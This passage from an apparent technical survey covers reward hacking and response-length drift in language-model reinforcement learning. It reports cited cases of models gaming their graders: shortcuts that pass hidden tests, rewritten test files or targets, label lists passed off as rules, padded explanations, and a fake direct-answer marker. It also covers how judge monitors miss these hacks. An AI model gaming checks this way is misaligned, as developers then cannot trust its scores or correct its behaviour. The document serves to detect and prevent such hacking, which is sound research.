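*EvilGenie* tried several of these methods on coding agents. It withheld 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten. In three cases, Anthropic's Claude Code wrote a shortcut that passed both the visible and the hidden tests without solving the general problem, because the full test set covered the possible inputs poorly. Other programs were real attempts to solve the problem but failed a single hidden test because they were too slow or missed an unusual case. Adding more hidden tests from the same source would not fix the poor coverage.

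Language models that read the problem and the code did better. On problems with unambiguous tests, GPT-4.1 and one version of Claude Sonnet made no mistakes that the human reviewers could identify. This evidence is limited because the dataset contained only 12 examples of reward hacking. People also reviewed mainly the solutions that some automatic method had flagged, so a hack that every method missed would not have been counted.

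A change to the test files shows tampering only if it affected the result. *EvilGenie* also flagged any change to these files. Google's Gemini deleted the test script in six cases, but its solution was correct in all six, and it seems to have deleted the script as cleanup.

Judge models can catch hacks that hidden tests miss. *KernelBench-Verified* (2026) examined 453 GPU kernels written by language models, all of which had passed hidden tests on four kinds of input and run faster than a corrected baseline. Two judge models then read the code, and the audit confirmed six remaining hacks. These were 1.3% of the kernels, but a training run could make such hacks more common.

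Judge models can miss more wrong answers when the model they are checking is stronger, which can hide an increase in hacking between checkpoints. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which a verifier without reference answers rejected 68% of the wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% of those from a strong one. Suppose the share of hacked responses doubles from 5% to 10% while the judge's detection rate halves from 90% to 45%. Ignoring false alarms, the measured failure rate is 4.5% at both checkpoints. Auditors therefore need to measure the judge's detection rate on responses from both checkpoints.

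Checking a judge's accuracy requires human labels. *Countdown-Code* compared its judge, GPT-5 nano, with human annotators on programs from eight versions of its models. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, ranged from 0.60 to 0.81. A judge at the lower end of that range is good enough to find responses worth reading, but not to detect a change of a few percentage points in the share of responses that are hacked.

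Some tasks allow a nearly exact check, such as verifying a formal proof with a proof checker. Tests that force the model to answer early show whether it needed its reasoning, but they don't check whether the answer is right.

### Renaming the trains

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) presents a transformation that can test an answer without asking the model for a new one. The paper uses the logic benchmark on which models listed labels case by case instead of stating a rule. In a small example, train 0 has a red car and travels east, train 1 has a blue car and travels west, and the model must write a rule that explains the directions. A good answer is that a train travels east if it has a red car. The shortcut is to write that train 0 travels east and train 1 travels west. A verifier that checks only whether an answer reproduces the labels accepts both.

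Isomorphic perturbation testing renames the trains and cars but keeps their colours and the relations between them. It then checks the original answer against the renamed problem. The red-car rule still works, but the list fails because the train names it uses no longer exist. An answer that passes the original problem and fails the renamed one counts as a shortcut. The test also catches lists disguised as rules, such as a GPT-5 answer that looked like a general rule but had conditions naming individual cars.

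Helff and colleagues ran the test on 1,000 problems, 250 at each of four levels of difficulty. These are the shortcut counts for some of the models, with the share of hard problems that each solved with a rule that survived renaming:

| Model | Basic | Easy | Medium | Hard | Hard problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 50% |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8% |
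| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 0 | 0 | 14 | 18 | 23% |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 0 | 1 | 23 | 59 | 44% |
| GPT-5 nano | 0 | 37 | 147 | 184 | 3% |
| OLMo-3 32B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2% |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 2 | 1 | 3 | 7 | 2% |

GPT-5 nano found a valid rule for only 3% of the hard problems, but a verifier that checks only labels would score it at about 77% on them. Shortcuts were much more common on medium and hard problems than on the others, so an audit of easy problems would have missed most of the shortcuts.

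With more reasoning, GPT-5 mini produced more valid rules but also more shortcuts. On hard tasks, shortcuts made up none of the answers that a label check would accept at low reasoning effort, about 24% at medium effort and 35% at high effort. An audit should therefore use the same reasoning budget as the training run.

Eight models that Helff and colleagues classify as trained without RLVR took no shortcuts. This alone doesn't show that RLVR causes shortcuts, because the classification of OpenAI's models is an assumption, the models differ in many other ways, and two OLMo models trained with RLVR also took none. OLMo-3 and OLMo-3.1 are more closely matched, since the later model had the same kind of training for longer, but 13 shortcuts in 1,000 problems is a small number.

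The best evidence comes from Helff and colleagues, who trained two copies of a seven-billion-parameter OLMo-3 model for about 500 steps. They rewarded one copy using the label check and the other using the check on renamed problems, then scored both copies with both checks. In the run with the label check, the two scores rose together until about step 250. The label score then kept climbing while the renamed score levelled off, and by step 500 they were about 3.5 points apart on a ten-point scale. In the other run, the gap stayed near zero.

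The runs used the same starting model and training setup, so the verifier is the most likely cause of the difference. There was only one run of each kind, so it is unclear how much the gap would vary by chance. The experiment also covers only one type of problem, and Helff and colleagues leave open whether the result extends to mathematics or larger models.

Renaming catches only answers that depend on names. In the two-train example, the rule "a train travels east if it has no blue car" would pass both checks, even if the intended rule is about red cars. Adding trains with cars of other colours would distinguish the two rules.

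The method also needs an answer that still applies to the transformed problem, such as a rule or a program. A final integer usually won't, so for most maths problems the model has to answer a changed version. If an engineer replaces the constant 113 in the circle problem with 135, the radius becomes 5√2, the smallest x is 11 − 5√2, and the requested sum is 18. If the prompt still ends with "ref: 19", a policy that copies the key will answer 19, and the wrong answer reveals the copying.

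The same change doesn't expose the wrong simplification. A policy that simplifies √50 to 2√5 instead of 5√2 still gets the correct answer, 11 + 2 + 5 = 18, because swapping the two numbers doesn't change their sum. Asking for k + 2m + n in the original problem would expose the error, because the correct expression gives 25 and the wrong one gives 21. Each transformation has to target a specific gap, which is one reason to list the known gaps before training.

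### Closing the suspected gap

Once the audit points to a particular gap, an engineer can test its effect by removing it. The quicker test, which needs no training, is to delete the leaked keys from the prompts and run the late checkpoint on the same problems. If its acceptance rate falls back towards the early level, the extra reward came from the leak. The slower test is to close the gap and restart training from before the change, as in the paired train experiment. If the change no longer appears, it probably depended on the gap, although a few repeated runs are needed to rule out chance.

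Closing a gap in a grader doesn't necessarily make the task harder. Gupta and Joshi report that securing the graders in one set of agent tasks cut exploits from 6.5% to 0.8% without lowering task success. But the policy may then learn to exploit another gap, and narrowing a gap without closing it can backfire, as Egashira and colleagues found.

A team may also want to add the independent check to the reward. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies how to do this when the stronger check takes too many resources to run on every response. In one of the paper's environments, a model could pass a programming task by supplying its own test function, which the grader ran. About a quarter of the model's responses were hacks when the audits began.

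They found that the amount of hacking depends on which responses the strong check examines. GRPO gives a passing response a larger advantage when few other responses to the same problem pass, so hacks in those groups gain the most. When the audit started with the groups that had the fewest passes, hacking fell close to zero within about ten steps in all three runs. When it covered the same fraction of passing responses but chose groups at random, hacking was still at 36% to 52% late in training, and the audit used about twice as many checks.

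The size of the penalty for a detected hack also matters. If every passing response in a group is a hack and the audit gives each one the ordinary reward for failure, all the rewards are equal, so the group produces no update and the hack becomes no less likely. Li and colleagues instead set the reward for a detected hack as far below the failure reward as a pass is above it, so the update that would have made the hack more likely makes it less likely.

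This selection rule is for correcting a policy; measuring the hacked share still requires a random sample. Li and colleagues also assume that the strong check is reliable and that its errors don't depend on the policy. But once the check sets part of the reward, training can favour responses that exploit its errors, so the next audit needs a different check.

### Runs that recorded the true reward

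A few experiments measured the true reward throughout training, so they show how an audit's results would have changed over a run. In *Countdown-Code*, a model must combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target. The model returns a solution file and the file that tests it, and earns reward if the test passes. A separate check, which the model is not trained on, compares the expression with the original numbers and target. Given 6, 83, 96 and 10 and a target of 57, one model tried several sums, changed the target to 175 and submitted 96 + 83 + 6 − 10.

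Of eight models trained directly on this reward, two learned to hack, and their true reward levelled off. The other six improved at the real task despite the same loophole. The researchers then fine-tuned models on 15,599 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini, about 1.2% of which cheated, before starting reinforcement learning. Two models that had not hacked before, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B, hacked in 80% to 90% of their responses at the peak, while their true reward fell. Llama-3.1-8B still hardly hacked.

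The fine-tuned models began reinforcement learning with hacking rates close to zero, so an audit of the starting checkpoint would have found almost no hacking. When Qwen2.5-7B was trained again without the cheating examples in its fine-tuning data, hacking stayed near zero and true reward reached about 0.78.

The models also hacked in different ways. Qwen2.5-7B nearly always rewrote the test file, while Qwen2.5-3B, trained without the o4-mini examples, always changed the target in the solution file. A monitor that checked only the test file would have caught almost all of the larger model's hacks but none of the smaller model's.

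True reward is harder to define for open-ended questions. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer medical and science questions. A judge model scored each answer against a rubric, a weighted list of criteria written for that question. Three stronger models from different companies scored the same answers against the same rubrics, but their scores did not affect the reward.

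Every 25 steps, the researchers looked at criteria that the training judge now credited but had not credited at the previous checkpoint. Their exploitation rate is the weighted fraction of these new credits that all three stronger judges reject:

$$E(t)=\frac{\sum w\,N_t\,J_t}{\sum w\,N_t}$$

Here w is a criterion's weight, N_t is 1 if the credit is new at checkpoint t, and J_t is 1 if the whole panel rejects it. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the rate rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With a stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, the rate stayed between 15% and 21% on medical questions and between 19% and 28% on science questions, with no upward trend.

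Part of the rise under the weak judge could come from how the rate is defined. When a policy stops improving, it earns fewer deserved new credits, but the judge's random errors keep adding undeserved ones, so the rate can rise without any new exploit. Other results point to real exploitation, though. The training judge's scores rose much more than the panel's. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the policy trained with the strong judge was still improving at the end.

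Mahmoud and colleagues don't treat the panel as ground truth. A panel that uses the same rubric can't detect problems the rubric doesn't cover. Judges who compared whole answers without a rubric preferred the original model to the one trained with the stronger judge. They found the trained model's answers more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. The rubrics mostly rewarded including particular content. An audit of this run therefore needs a check based on what the designer wanted from an answer, not just a judge that applies the rubric more accurately.

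*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) avoids this uncertainty by using a task whose true reward can be computed exactly. A set of rules allows or blocks a request based on ten features, such as the user's role and the tool requested. The model must explain each decision by citing the features that determined it. There are only 124,416 possible requests, so a program can work out exactly which features determined the decision. The true reward is high when an explanation cites those features and few others.

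The researchers then trained a four-billion-parameter model for 150 steps with this exact reward or with one of several flawed versions. Before training, they also measured how often each verifier preferred the worse of two explanations. The model's true reward started at 0.731. Where the table gives two final values, they come from two runs:

| Verifier | Prefers the worse explanation | Final true reward | Effect |
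|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0% | 0.838, 0.905 | Explanations improved |
| Checks only that the cited features are enough to force the decision | 21% | 0.667, 0.639 | Policy cited unnecessary features |
| Checks only that no important feature is missing | 13% | 0.692 | Policy cited unnecessary features |
| Checks only the allow-or-block decision | 50% | 0.714 | Nearly every response passed, leaving almost no training signal |
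| Misreads each feature 15% of the time | 14% | 0.678, 0.648 | Errors weakened the signal |
| Cannot distinguish some related features | 3% | 0.844, 0.806 | Little or no harm |

The second row is a clear case of reward hacking. In the run that ended at 0.667, the verifier's own score on new problems reached 0.940. The policy had learned to cite unnecessary features, in one case eight when three were enough, and this verifier does not penalize them. The average length of the explanations still fell from 65 to 57 words, so a length curve would not have revealed the padding.

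How often a verifier scores the worse explanation higher doesn't by itself predict how much damage it does in training. The verifier that checked only the decision was no better than chance at ranking explanations, yet it did less harm than the one that rewarded padding, because it soon gave almost every response the same reward. Arunkumar and colleagues found that, for the same amount of misranking, verifiers that score explanations too generously did more damage than those that score them too harshly. They therefore recommend testing, before training, how well a verifier ranks explanations and whether its errors are too generous or too harsh.

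They repeated the experiment with different software, a second model and several other changes. The verifier that invited padding lowered true reward in all ten repeat runs, clearly in seven. The drop was only 0.017 to 0.096, compared with about 0.22 in the original experiment, and they could not explain why it was smaller. A test before training can therefore indicate what kind of failure to expect, but not how severe it will be. The evidence comes from one narrow task on which an exact answer is possible.

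A final test used access rules from real software that the models had not seen in training. The model that had learned to pad got the highest combined score of any version, 0.779, but tied for the lowest precision, the share of cited features that mattered. Citing nearly everything was a good way to raise the combined score on these rules. Although that score was exact and the problems were new, only the separate precision figure showed that the padding had carried over.

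## Longer reasoning

DeepSeek-R1-Zero's responses grew longer as its accuracy rose, and Liu and colleagues note that researchers often take such growth as a sign of advanced reasoning. Sometimes it is, because the model may use the extra tokens for useful work, such as checking a step or trying a second method. But responses also lengthen when the algorithm penalises long failures too lightly, when a habit that helps on hard problems spreads to easy ones, and when a verifier or judge gives credit for padding. A plot of average length can look the same in all four cases, so each cause needs a separate test.

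### Why GRPO is lenient with long failures

Every token in a rollout has the same advantage, but GRPO doesn't give the tokens of every rollout the same weight. Leaving out the clipping rule, it maximises

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_i A_i\,\bar\rho_i, \qquad \bar\rho_i = \frac{\rho_{i,1}+\rho_{i,2}+\dots+\rho_{i,L_i}}{L_i}$$

where L_i is the number of tokens in response i, and ρ_{i,t} is the probability of its t-th token under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. The division by L_i turns the sum over a response's tokens into an average. At the start of an update, the gradient is

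$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_i \frac{A_i}{L_i}\,\nabla\log\pi(y_i)$$

where y_i is response i, so each response counts as if its advantage were A_i/L_i.

Suppose two rollouts for the circle problem both fail, one after 500 tokens and the other after 5,000, and each has an advantage of −1. Dividing by length gives each token of the short failure −0.002 and each token of the long one −0.0002. The short failure therefore loses probability faster, so the failures that remain are longer on average. Two correct rollouts of the same lengths would get +0.002 and +0.0002 per token, which favours short correct answers.

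Liu and colleagues' correction, Dr. GRPO (for "GRPO Done Right"), divides by a constant, such as the maximum response length, instead of L_i, and drops the division by the standard deviation. If half the group passes, a failure's advantage becomes −0.5, and with a constant of 5,000 every token in either failure gets −0.0001. The two failures now lose probability at the same relative rate. Liu and colleagues show that this restores the ordinary gradient of expected reward, apart from a constant factor.

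The bias lengthens wrong answers but also shortens correct ones, so it does not always raise average length. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) finds that the two effects roughly balance within a GRPO step. It reports a stronger bias in GSPO, a variant that clips whole responses instead of single tokens.

*Fast-Slow Thinking GRPO for Large Vision-Language Model Reasoning* (2025) argues that hard training problems increase response length because they produce more wrong rollouts. That can't be the full explanation, since GRPO's advantages sum to zero. If 4 of 16 rollouts pass, each success gets an advantage of +1.73 and each failure gets −0.58, so the totals are about +6.9 and −6.9. Whether training pushes length up or down depends on how the lengths of correct and wrong answers differ.

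Suppose a group contains two correct answers of 1,000 tokens each and two wrong ones, of 1,000 and 9,000 tokens. The corrected update shortens the average response by about 40 tokens for each percentage point of accuracy it gains, according to the covariance formula. GRPO's update shortens it by only about 17 tokens per point. GRPO still favours shorter responses here, but it gives a very long failure much less influence than it should.

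The bias can also occur in runs that use PPO, GRPO's predecessor. The PPO formula doesn't divide by response length, but Liu and colleagues found that all five open-source implementations they examined do. They suspect that programmers carried the habit over from pretraining, where every sequence has the same length and the division is harmless. An engineer therefore has to check the loss code, not just the algorithm's name, to tell whether a run has the bias.

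### Where the extra tokens appear

Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on MATH problems with GRPO and with Dr. GRPO. In both runs, responses lengthened as reward rose. With GRPO they kept lengthening after the reward gains had slowed, while Dr. GRPO limited their growth. On five benchmarks, the model trained with Dr. GRPO gave much shorter wrong answers and was no less accurate. The results were similar for a Llama model with extra mathematical pretraining. Under GRPO, its accuracy and response length rose together, which could easily be mistaken for the emergence of long reasoning, but Dr. GRPO removed much of the growth in length. Because Dr. GRPO changes both divisions at once, these comparisons don't isolate the effect of dividing by length.

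Samineni and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on the Countdown number game and measured the lengths of correct and wrong answers separately. Under GRPO, correct answers grew slightly longer, while wrong ones shortened at first and then grew much longer. A simpler method that raised the probability of accepted responses and lowered that of rejected ones produced the same pattern. When they trained on accepted responses alone, correct and wrong answers stayed about equally long.

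The length bias predicts this, but the set of wrong answers also changes during training. GRPO ended with 71.4% of the test problems correct, compared with 53.6% for training on accepted responses alone. The problems GRPO still failed were probably harder, and harder problems tend to lead to longer attempts. Comparing lengths only on problems that both checkpoints fail would remove much of this effect.

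Removing the division can also make responses longer. DAPO averages over all tokens in a batch, so every token has the same weight however long its response is. When Wu and colleagues added this rule to their own training method, the average response on AIME 2024 grew from 5,151 to 6,334 tokens and accuracy fell from 52.2% to 49.5%. They explain that long responses then receive a larger share of the gradient. The formula above suggests a related reason, which is that GRPO's division favours short correct answers and DAPO's rule does not. *λ-GRPO* (2025) describes DAPO and Dr. GRPO as only partial remedies for length bias.

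The most direct test is to restart training from a checkpoint saved before responses began to lengthen, changing only the loss so that it divides by a constant instead of by response length. If responses no longer lengthen in several repeated runs and held-out accuracy rises as before, dividing by response length caused the growth.

### Long answers are more often wrong

Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) found in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* that longer responses to six mathematics benchmarks were more likely to be wrong, especially beyond 10,000 tokens. The pattern was stronger in models trained by reinforcement learning than in models fine-tuned on written solutions. Responses near the 32,000-token limit almost always failed, partly because they ran out of tokens, but longer responses were also more likely to be wrong among those that finished.

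These figures pool easy and hard problems, so difficulty alone could produce the pattern. Hard problems need longer solutions, and models fail them more often. *Correct, Concise and Complete* (2026) reports longer responses at the higher difficulty levels of MATH-500. *Too long; didn't solve* (2026) found that models failed more often on problems with longer reference solutions, which the models never saw. The rank correlation was 0.32, although solution length also depends on who wrote the solution.

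Comparing answers to the same problem removes this confounding. *Re²* (2026) sampled 128 responses per problem and still found that longer responses were less accurate. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) adjusted each response's length for the typical length of correct answers to that question. On questions that the models solved only some of the time, accuracy peaked at or slightly below this typical length and was lower for shorter or longer responses. Length made little difference on questions that the models nearly always solved or nearly always failed.

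Difficulty doesn't fully explain the correlation, but what remains doesn't mean that extra reasoning causes errors. *Re²* traces most of the long responses to a serious mistake near the beginning, such as choosing the wrong approach. In the circle problem, a policy that gets a sign wrong while completing the square may generate thousands of tokens trying to resolve an impossible radius. The mistake causes both the length and the failure, and stopping the response earlier wouldn't correct it.

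The words in a response are no better as evidence. In *Logic-RL*, Xie, Gao and colleagues (2025) compared the rewards of responses with and without certain words. Responses containing "verify" scored higher and those containing "recheck" scored lower, although both words describe the same activity. Responses spelling the word "re-evaluate" scored higher, while those spelling it "reevaluate" scored lower. Liu and colleagues also found that DeepSeek-R1-Zero's answers were not necessarily more accurate when they contained self-reflection.

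### Making a model reason for longer

Xie and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on puzzles in which each islander either always tells the truth or always lies. Over the first 1,000 steps, the model's average response length grew from 500 to 2,000 tokens. By the end of training, its accuracy had risen from 19% to 89%. Judging only by these figures, the longer responses seem to have caused the improvement.

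Xie and colleagues then compared two other runs that used the same algorithm and starting model. In one, responses became slightly shorter while reward and validation accuracy rose. In the other, responses kept lengthening, but neither reward nor accuracy improved. The runs also differed in their training settings and in the difficulty of their puzzles, so we can't tell from the comparison what lengthened the responses in the second run. But it shows that longer responses are neither necessary nor sufficient for improvement. They conclude that length is probably a by-product of training.

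A stronger test changes the length directly, as Lee, Yu and colleagues (2026) did in *Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models* while studying a way to move reasoning ability between models. They copied a block of neighbouring layers from a reasoning model into a chat model with the same architecture, without further training. Across six chat models, average accuracy rose by 3.2 points on 87 MATH problems, 4.2 on AIME 2024 and 5.1 on AIME 2025. The responses also became longer, so they asked whether length alone could explain the gains.

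They took five of the unmodified chat models and forced them to continue. Whenever a model stopped before a set length, they appended the word "Wait" and let it carry on, up to eight times on the MATH problems and 16 times on AIME. The shorter target was based on the typical length of the modified model's responses. On AIME 2024, accuracy in percent was as follows:

| Chat model | Unmodified | Forced, shorter target | Forced, longer target | With copied layers |
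|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3B | 25.8 | 29.2 | 27.5 | 38.3 |
| Ministral 8B | 36.1 | 38.1 | 38.9 | 43.1 |
| Ministral 14B | 45.0 | 41.7 | 43.6 | 51.9 |
| Qwen 14B | 13.6 | 11.1 | 10.0 | 22.2 |
| Llama 8B | 5.8 | 4.2 | 4.2 | 3.6 |

Forced continuation helped two models slightly and made the other three worse, while the copied layers helped every model except Llama, which could hardly solve these problems. Results on AIME 2025 were similar. Results on MATH were less clear, because with the shorter target, forced continuation scored slightly higher than the copied layers in two of the Ministral models. Each condition had only three runs, and many of the confidence intervals overlap.

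On this evidence, extra tokens alone don't reliably produce the gains of a reasoning model. But the experiment included no reinforcement learning run, and the lengths did not match in every comparison. A model that continues only because someone appended "Wait" may also have nothing useful left to try, whereas a trained policy can learn when another check is worthwhile.

Shortening the later checkpoint's reasoning is a more informative way to judge a training run. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that a lower token limit reduced accuracy, but a response that hits the limit usually has no final answer, so it fails even if the part cut off was padding. An engineer can avoid this problem by stopping the reasoning at several points and prompting for an answer each time. If accuracy on held-out problems keeps rising up to the new, longer length, the extra reasoning is useful. If accuracy levels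 off at the old length, something else probably caused the growth.

### Longer answers to problems already solved

Extra reasoning is least likely to help on problems the model already solves every time. Yet Wu and colleagues found that answers to such problems grew longer during their runs, even though the answers' advantages were all zero. They call this length shift and saw it on both training and held-out problems.

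To find the cause, they counted words such as "wait" and "however" in answers to test problems. These words became more common both on problems the model always solved and on problems it solved less than 60% of the time, and the increase was larger on the hard ones. Response length followed the same pattern. They take this as evidence that the habit spreads from hard problems to easy ones.

Because the advantages on easy problems were zero, the growth in response length there almost certainly came from training on other problems. There is weaker evidence that it came from useful reasoning on hard problems. Wu and colleagues used standard GRPO, which divides by response length, so longer failures on hard problems could also have spread to easy ones. They also saw answers to the solved problems lengthen during supervised fine-tuning, but training on long written solutions directly trains a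 model to write longer answers. Repeating the run without the hard problems, and again with a constant divisor, would help separate these explanations.

Their remedy, Dynamic Outlier Truncation, shortens responses only where the whole group is correct. For each such group, it computes the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the lengths and cuts any response that exceeds

$$T = \mu + 3\sigma$$

by at least 32 tokens. The verifier then scores the shortened response again. Suppose 31 of 32 correct rollouts have 1,000 tokens and one has 5,000. The mean is 1,125 and the standard deviation about 700, so the method cuts the long response at about 3,200 tokens. Without a final answer it now fails and gets an advantage of about −5.6, while the others get +0.18 each. A group that gave no training signal now discourages the extra length.

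The method cut fewer than 0.5% of responses during training. Wu and colleagues combined it with a penalty on abrupt changes to certain tokens, a sampling rule that kept enough informative problems in each batch, and a limit of about 8,000 or 4,000 tokens per training response. The results on AIME 2024 were:

| Model size | Before training | 8,000-token limit | 4,000-token limit |
|---|---|---|---|
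| 1.5 billion | 30.0%, 15,498 tokens | 52.2%, 5,151 tokens | 43.1%, 3,342 tokens |
| 7 billion | 55.1%, 13,088 tokens | 62.6%, 4,903 tokens | 54.8%, 2,958 tokens |
| 32 billion | 72.4%, 10,299 tokens | 73.2%, 4,151 tokens | 65.3%, 2,622 tokens |

With the tighter limit, the smallest model used 78% fewer tokens and gained 13.1 points in accuracy. But truncating outliers accounts for only a small part of improvements like these. When Wu and colleagues left truncation out of the 8,000-token run, the smallest model still reached 51.5% accuracy with 6,879 tokens, so the rest of the method produced about five sixths of the reduction in tokens and nearly all the gain in accuracy.

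The 32-billion-parameter model lost 7.1 points under the tighter limit and 3.5 on AIME 2025, while its score on the easier MATH-500 rose slightly, from 94.3% to 94.5%. The same truncation rule did no harm with the looser limit, so the tighter token limit is a more likely cause than the rule. The tighter limit apparently removed some reasoning that was useful on hard problems.

Another experiment supports this. When Wu and colleagues applied truncation to every group instead of only those where all the rollouts were correct, the smallest model's accuracy fell from 52.2% to 47.8%, and it saved almost no additional tokens. Truncating at one or two standard deviations instead of three made training collapse.

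Training on one kind of problem can also shorten responses on another. Wu and colleagues trained only on mathematics, but the smallest model's average response on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, fell from 13,706 to 6,903 tokens. The model's accuracy on that benchmark rose from 16.4% to 22.6%.

An engineer can test for spillover with little effort by setting aside, before training, a few hundred problems that the starting model solves in every one of, say, 32 attempts. They then measure the length of the model's answers to these problems at each checkpoint. Answers that get longer over training suggest spillover.

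### Padding that earns credit

A verifier that checks only the final answer doesn't reward padding, but one that checks more of the response can reward length. Xie and colleagues also rewarded the model for putting its reasoning and answer inside the right markers. Under an early version of this rule, the model repeated the question, added irrelevant nonsense or wrote "thinking process here" where the reasoning belonged. It also guessed repeatedly, which can earn reward if a checker accepts any response that contains the right answer. Xie and colleagues tightened the rule until each marker had to appear exactly once and in the right order.

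Judge models leave more room for padding, particularly when a rubric rewards added content but doesn't penalize irrelevance. To test for padding, an engineer can remove the suspect passages from about 200 accepted responses and submit both versions to the training verifier and to an independent check. If removal lowers the training verifier's score but not the independent one, the passages earned reward as padding. If both scores fall, the passages probably contributed something the designer wanted. The engineer should also remove similar amounts of text from responses written before the increase in length, since cutting any text can make a response harder to follow.

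This test applies only to text the verifier receives. If the verifier receives only a final explanation, deleting part of the hidden reasoning can't change the score. Long reasoning may also contribute nothing to the answer even when it looks relevant, because a model can copy a leaked answer and then write a derivation that leads to it.

### The verdict for each cause

The verdict depends partly on the length limit in the verifier-intent statement:

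| Cause | Evidence for it | Within the length limit | Over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful computation | Held-out accuracy falls when the model must answer sooner | Legitimate strategy | Harmful drift |
| Optimiser bias | Growth stops with a constant divisor, and accuracy holds | Benign drift | Harmful drift |
| Spillover | Answers lengthen on problems the model always solved | Benign drift | Harmful drift |
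| Padding | Removing text lowers only the training verifier's score | Exploitation | Exploitation |

The two benign verdicts depend on held-out correctness not falling and on the extra length not worsening anything else the statement requires. The maths statement allows up to 16,000 tokens, so an easy answer that grows from 1,000 tokens to 3,000 is benign drift. If a designer who pays for every token set a limit of 2,000 for easy problems, the same growth would be harmful.

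Several causes can operate in one run, and they have different remedies. A constant divisor addresses optimiser bias, and a better verifier addresses padding. For spillover, Wu and colleagues' results support shortening answers only on problems the model already solves reliably, because a limit on every problem also removes reasoning needed for the hard ones.

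## Terse answers and skipped reasoning

Suppose a policy used to spend 2,000 tokens on the circle problem and now spends 150. It may have learned to complete the square without detours, which is a gain in skill. The designer may have rewarded brevity, or the problem may have become so easy that the policy needs no written steps. The policy may also be copying the answer from a prompt that ends with "ref: 19". In every case, the verifier accepts the answer and the length curve falls in the same way.

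The quickest thing to check is whether the reward depends on length, because the answer is in the training code.

### Rewarding short answers

Ling, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard*, gave wrong answers a reward of 0 and correct answers of L tokens a reward of

$$1 + \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{L}}$$

where α sets the strength of the bonus for brevity. With α at 4, shortening a correct answer from 400 tokens to 100 raises its reward from 1.2 to 1.4. The same fourfold cut from 10,000 tokens to 2,500 raises it only from 1.04 to 1.08, so the bonus presses hardest on easy problems.

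They trained two small reasoning models on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and also tested them on harder mathematics. These are the accuracies and average lengths for the seven-billion-parameter model:

| Bonus strength α | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 92.6%, 1,629 tokens | 92.4%, 4,141 tokens | 54.7%, 12,816 tokens |
| 4 | 90.1%, 218 tokens | 91.3%, 1,906 tokens | 55.7%, 9,056 tokens |
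| 8 | 91.9%, 139 tokens | 88.5%, 1,362 tokens | 50.7%, 9,618 tokens |
| 10 | 87.6%, 133 tokens | 78.9%, 816 tokens | 42.3%, 7,242 tokens |

At α = 4, the model used 87% fewer tokens on GSM8K and lost 2.5 points of accuracy. At α = 10, it lost 5 points on GSM8K but more than 12 on each of the harder sets. At its strongest bonus, the smaller model scored 79.8% on GSM8K, up from 76.5% before training, but fell from 82.9% to 74.6% on MATH-500. A designer should test on hard problems because that run would have looked like an improvement if tested only on the kind of problem used in training.

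Before training, the models opened every answer with a separate block of reasoning. Afterwards, only 26 of 1,319 GSM8K answers and 162 of 500 MATH-500 answers did, while all 30 AIME answers still did. The short answers could still include some working. In one example, the trained model added two sums and subtracted the total from a target in 54 tokens, compared with 265 for the original model.

Under the decision table, the change counts as harmful drift even if accuracy falls by only 2.5 points. A designer who wants brevity should therefore specify in the verifier-intent statement how much accuracy loss is acceptable in exchange.

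The choice of algorithm also matters. Ling and colleagues abandoned GRPO because answers shortened so quickly that the model stopped improving at the task. This happens because GRPO divides advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose four correct rollouts have 400, 500, 600 and 700 tokens, and the reward is 1 minus a positive constant c times the length. The advantages are +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34 for any c, because the division cancels it. Even a penalty a thousand times smaller therefore changes nothing on problems the model always solves. Reducing the penalty helps only when a group contains both correct and wrong answers.

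A length penalty can eventually lengthen responses. In one experiment in *To Think or Not to Think*, the reward for every response, right or wrong, fell in proportion to its length. A four-billion-parameter model at first wrote shorter responses without losing accuracy, but its average response length later rose again, mainly because its wrong answers grew longer. *To Think or Not to Think* conjectures that continued pressure for brevity damaged the model's ability to complete a valid solution. The same reward also shortened a smaller model's answers, and that model's accuracy tended to improve on problems it had originally solved 25% to 50% of the time. Some of the text it dropped had apparently been leading it away from correct answers.

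How much a method shortens answers does not reliably predict how much it harms accuracy. Wu and colleagues tested several published alternatives to their outlier truncation on a model that initially scored 30.0% on AIME 2024 with an average of 15,498 tokens. LC-R1 cut the average to 8,000 tokens and lowered accuracy to 22.9%. DLER-R1 cut it further, to 3,354 tokens, but raised accuracy to 35.8%, although it lowered a larger model's accuracy from 55.1% to 50.6%. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) reports that simply adding a length penalty to a correctness reward often degrades performance, partly because the penalty does not match the difficulty of the problem.

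A bonus for brevity can also have a loophole. Some designers train hybrid models, which can either reason first or answer directly, and give a higher reward for a correct direct answer. *Thinking-Based Non-Thinking* (Gan, Liu et al., 2026) describes a scoring program that counts a response as direct if it begins with the marker that closes the reasoning block. A model called AutoThink learned to write this marker first and then reason anyway, with the usual "Wait" and "Alternatively". After its first stage of training, its supposedly direct answers on AIME 2024 averaged 10,845 tokens, compared with 11,976 for its openly reasoned ones.

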